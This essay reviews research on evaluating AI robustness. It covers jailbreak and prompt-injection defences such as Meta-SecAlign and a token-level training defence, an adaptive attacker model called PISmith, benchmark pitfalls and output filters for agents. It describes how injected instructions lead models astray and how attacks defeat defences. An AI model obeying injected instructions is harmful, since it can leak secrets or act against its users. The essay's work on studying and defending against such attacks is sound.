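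Researchers have overestimated the robustness of their defences for years. According to *RobustBench*, almost all the defences in one large study scored lower against AutoAttack than in their original papers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in language models, where published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed against adaptive attackers.

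Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, show how large the difference can be. They tested Meta-SecAlign, until then the strongest defence of its kind in their comparison, which trains a model to prefer replies that ignore injected instructions. They applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Undefended model | With Meta-SecAlign |
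|---|---|---|
| Six fixed attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% |
| Basic adaptive attack | 99.0% | 5.5% |
| PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% |

PISmith trains a second language model to attack the defended one, and counts the attack as successful if any of ten attempts works. The basic adaptive attack did worse than the fixed attacks, so a defence may pass an "adaptive" test only because the attack was weak.

Peng and colleagues' defence reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0%. During training, the defended model answers a text that contains an injected instruction. A copy of the original model is given the text without that instruction and rates each word or part of a word in the answer. These ratings teach the defended model which parts of its answer followed the injected instruction. Earlier methods rated the answer as a whole.

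This result is promising, but the team tested its own defence, and other researchers may find a better attack. The team also ran a fixed attack on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test for agents. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against the new defence and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. From those figures alone, a buyer would think the two defences were about equally good, but PISmith succeeded ten times as often against one as against the other. The two tests also used different tasks, which may partly explain why their results differ.

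Rando, Carlini and co-authors argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that language models have made robustness research harder because its problems are less clearly defined. The CIFAR-10 test has an exact limit on the attacker and one right answer for each picture. Nobody can set a comparable limit on what an applicant may write in a letter to the bank, and it's often unclear whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker. Peng and colleagues, for example, found their benchmark's official check for successful attacks unreliable, so they had two language models judge each likely success three times and counted it only if all six verdicts agreed.

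Researchers can also judge defences too strictly. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that researchers expect a defence to protect an isolated model perfectly, while attack papers can assume almost any access. In one published attack, a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. The employee would have to know about 24,700 of a week's access requests, but a doctor sees only around 140 patients in a week. Real attackers also have to explore a system first, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders can often notice this.

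A low score on RobustBench doesn't mean that a classifier is as easy to fool once deployed. This caveat applies less to an agent that reads messages from strangers.

### Does capability bring robustness with it?

A more capable model may cope better with natural changes, such as bad weather or a new camera, because it has usually learned from more varied examples. But in the pneumonia study, training on data from several hospitals didn't improve results for patients from other hospitals.

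Robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes can conflict. Croce and colleagues tested four models on pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three models with defences against attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. But a team that used RobustBench rankings to choose a model for foggy roads could make a serious mistake.

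*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined which safety benchmark scores rise with general capability. Many did, including some that test robustness on a fixed set of difficult inputs, but resistance to attacks aimed at a particular model mostly did not. A developer who had only made a model more capable could therefore present its higher scores on the benchmarks that track capability as progress on safety.

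Later attack results support the same conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues studied CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures and can recognise many things without further training. They found that the pictures it strongly matches to a description vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, about as many as for a string of meaningless letters. PISmith's attacks succeeded 97.9% of the time against undefended Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer model. The tests of Opus 5 suggest that some commercial models have become much harder to attack, but their developers worked on this deliberately. The evidence doesn't show that greater capability alone would have produced the improvement.

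### Limiting what the system can do

Developers can put fixed rules around a model to limit the damage when it is fooled, even if nobody can make it resist every attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to keep secrets eventually failed, while a fixed filter on its replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

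The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the model's confidential instructions, and the test counts leaks by searching replies for much the same text, so both could miss a secret that the model gave away in an altered form. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such systems, and the paper recommends them. The finding that the other defences failed is stronger evidence, because the test was more likely to miss a leak than to record one that didn't happen.

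The principle doesn't depend on this one test. If bank staff already check every change of account, a rule in ordinary code could block loans to any account staff hadn't verified, even if an injected instruction had fooled the model. The rule wouldn't stop the model from giving an applicant false information or revealing another customer's details, so the bank would need separate limits on what the agent can read and say. Each limit also makes the agent less useful. A customer who wanted to change accounts on a Sunday would have to wait for someone to verify the new one.
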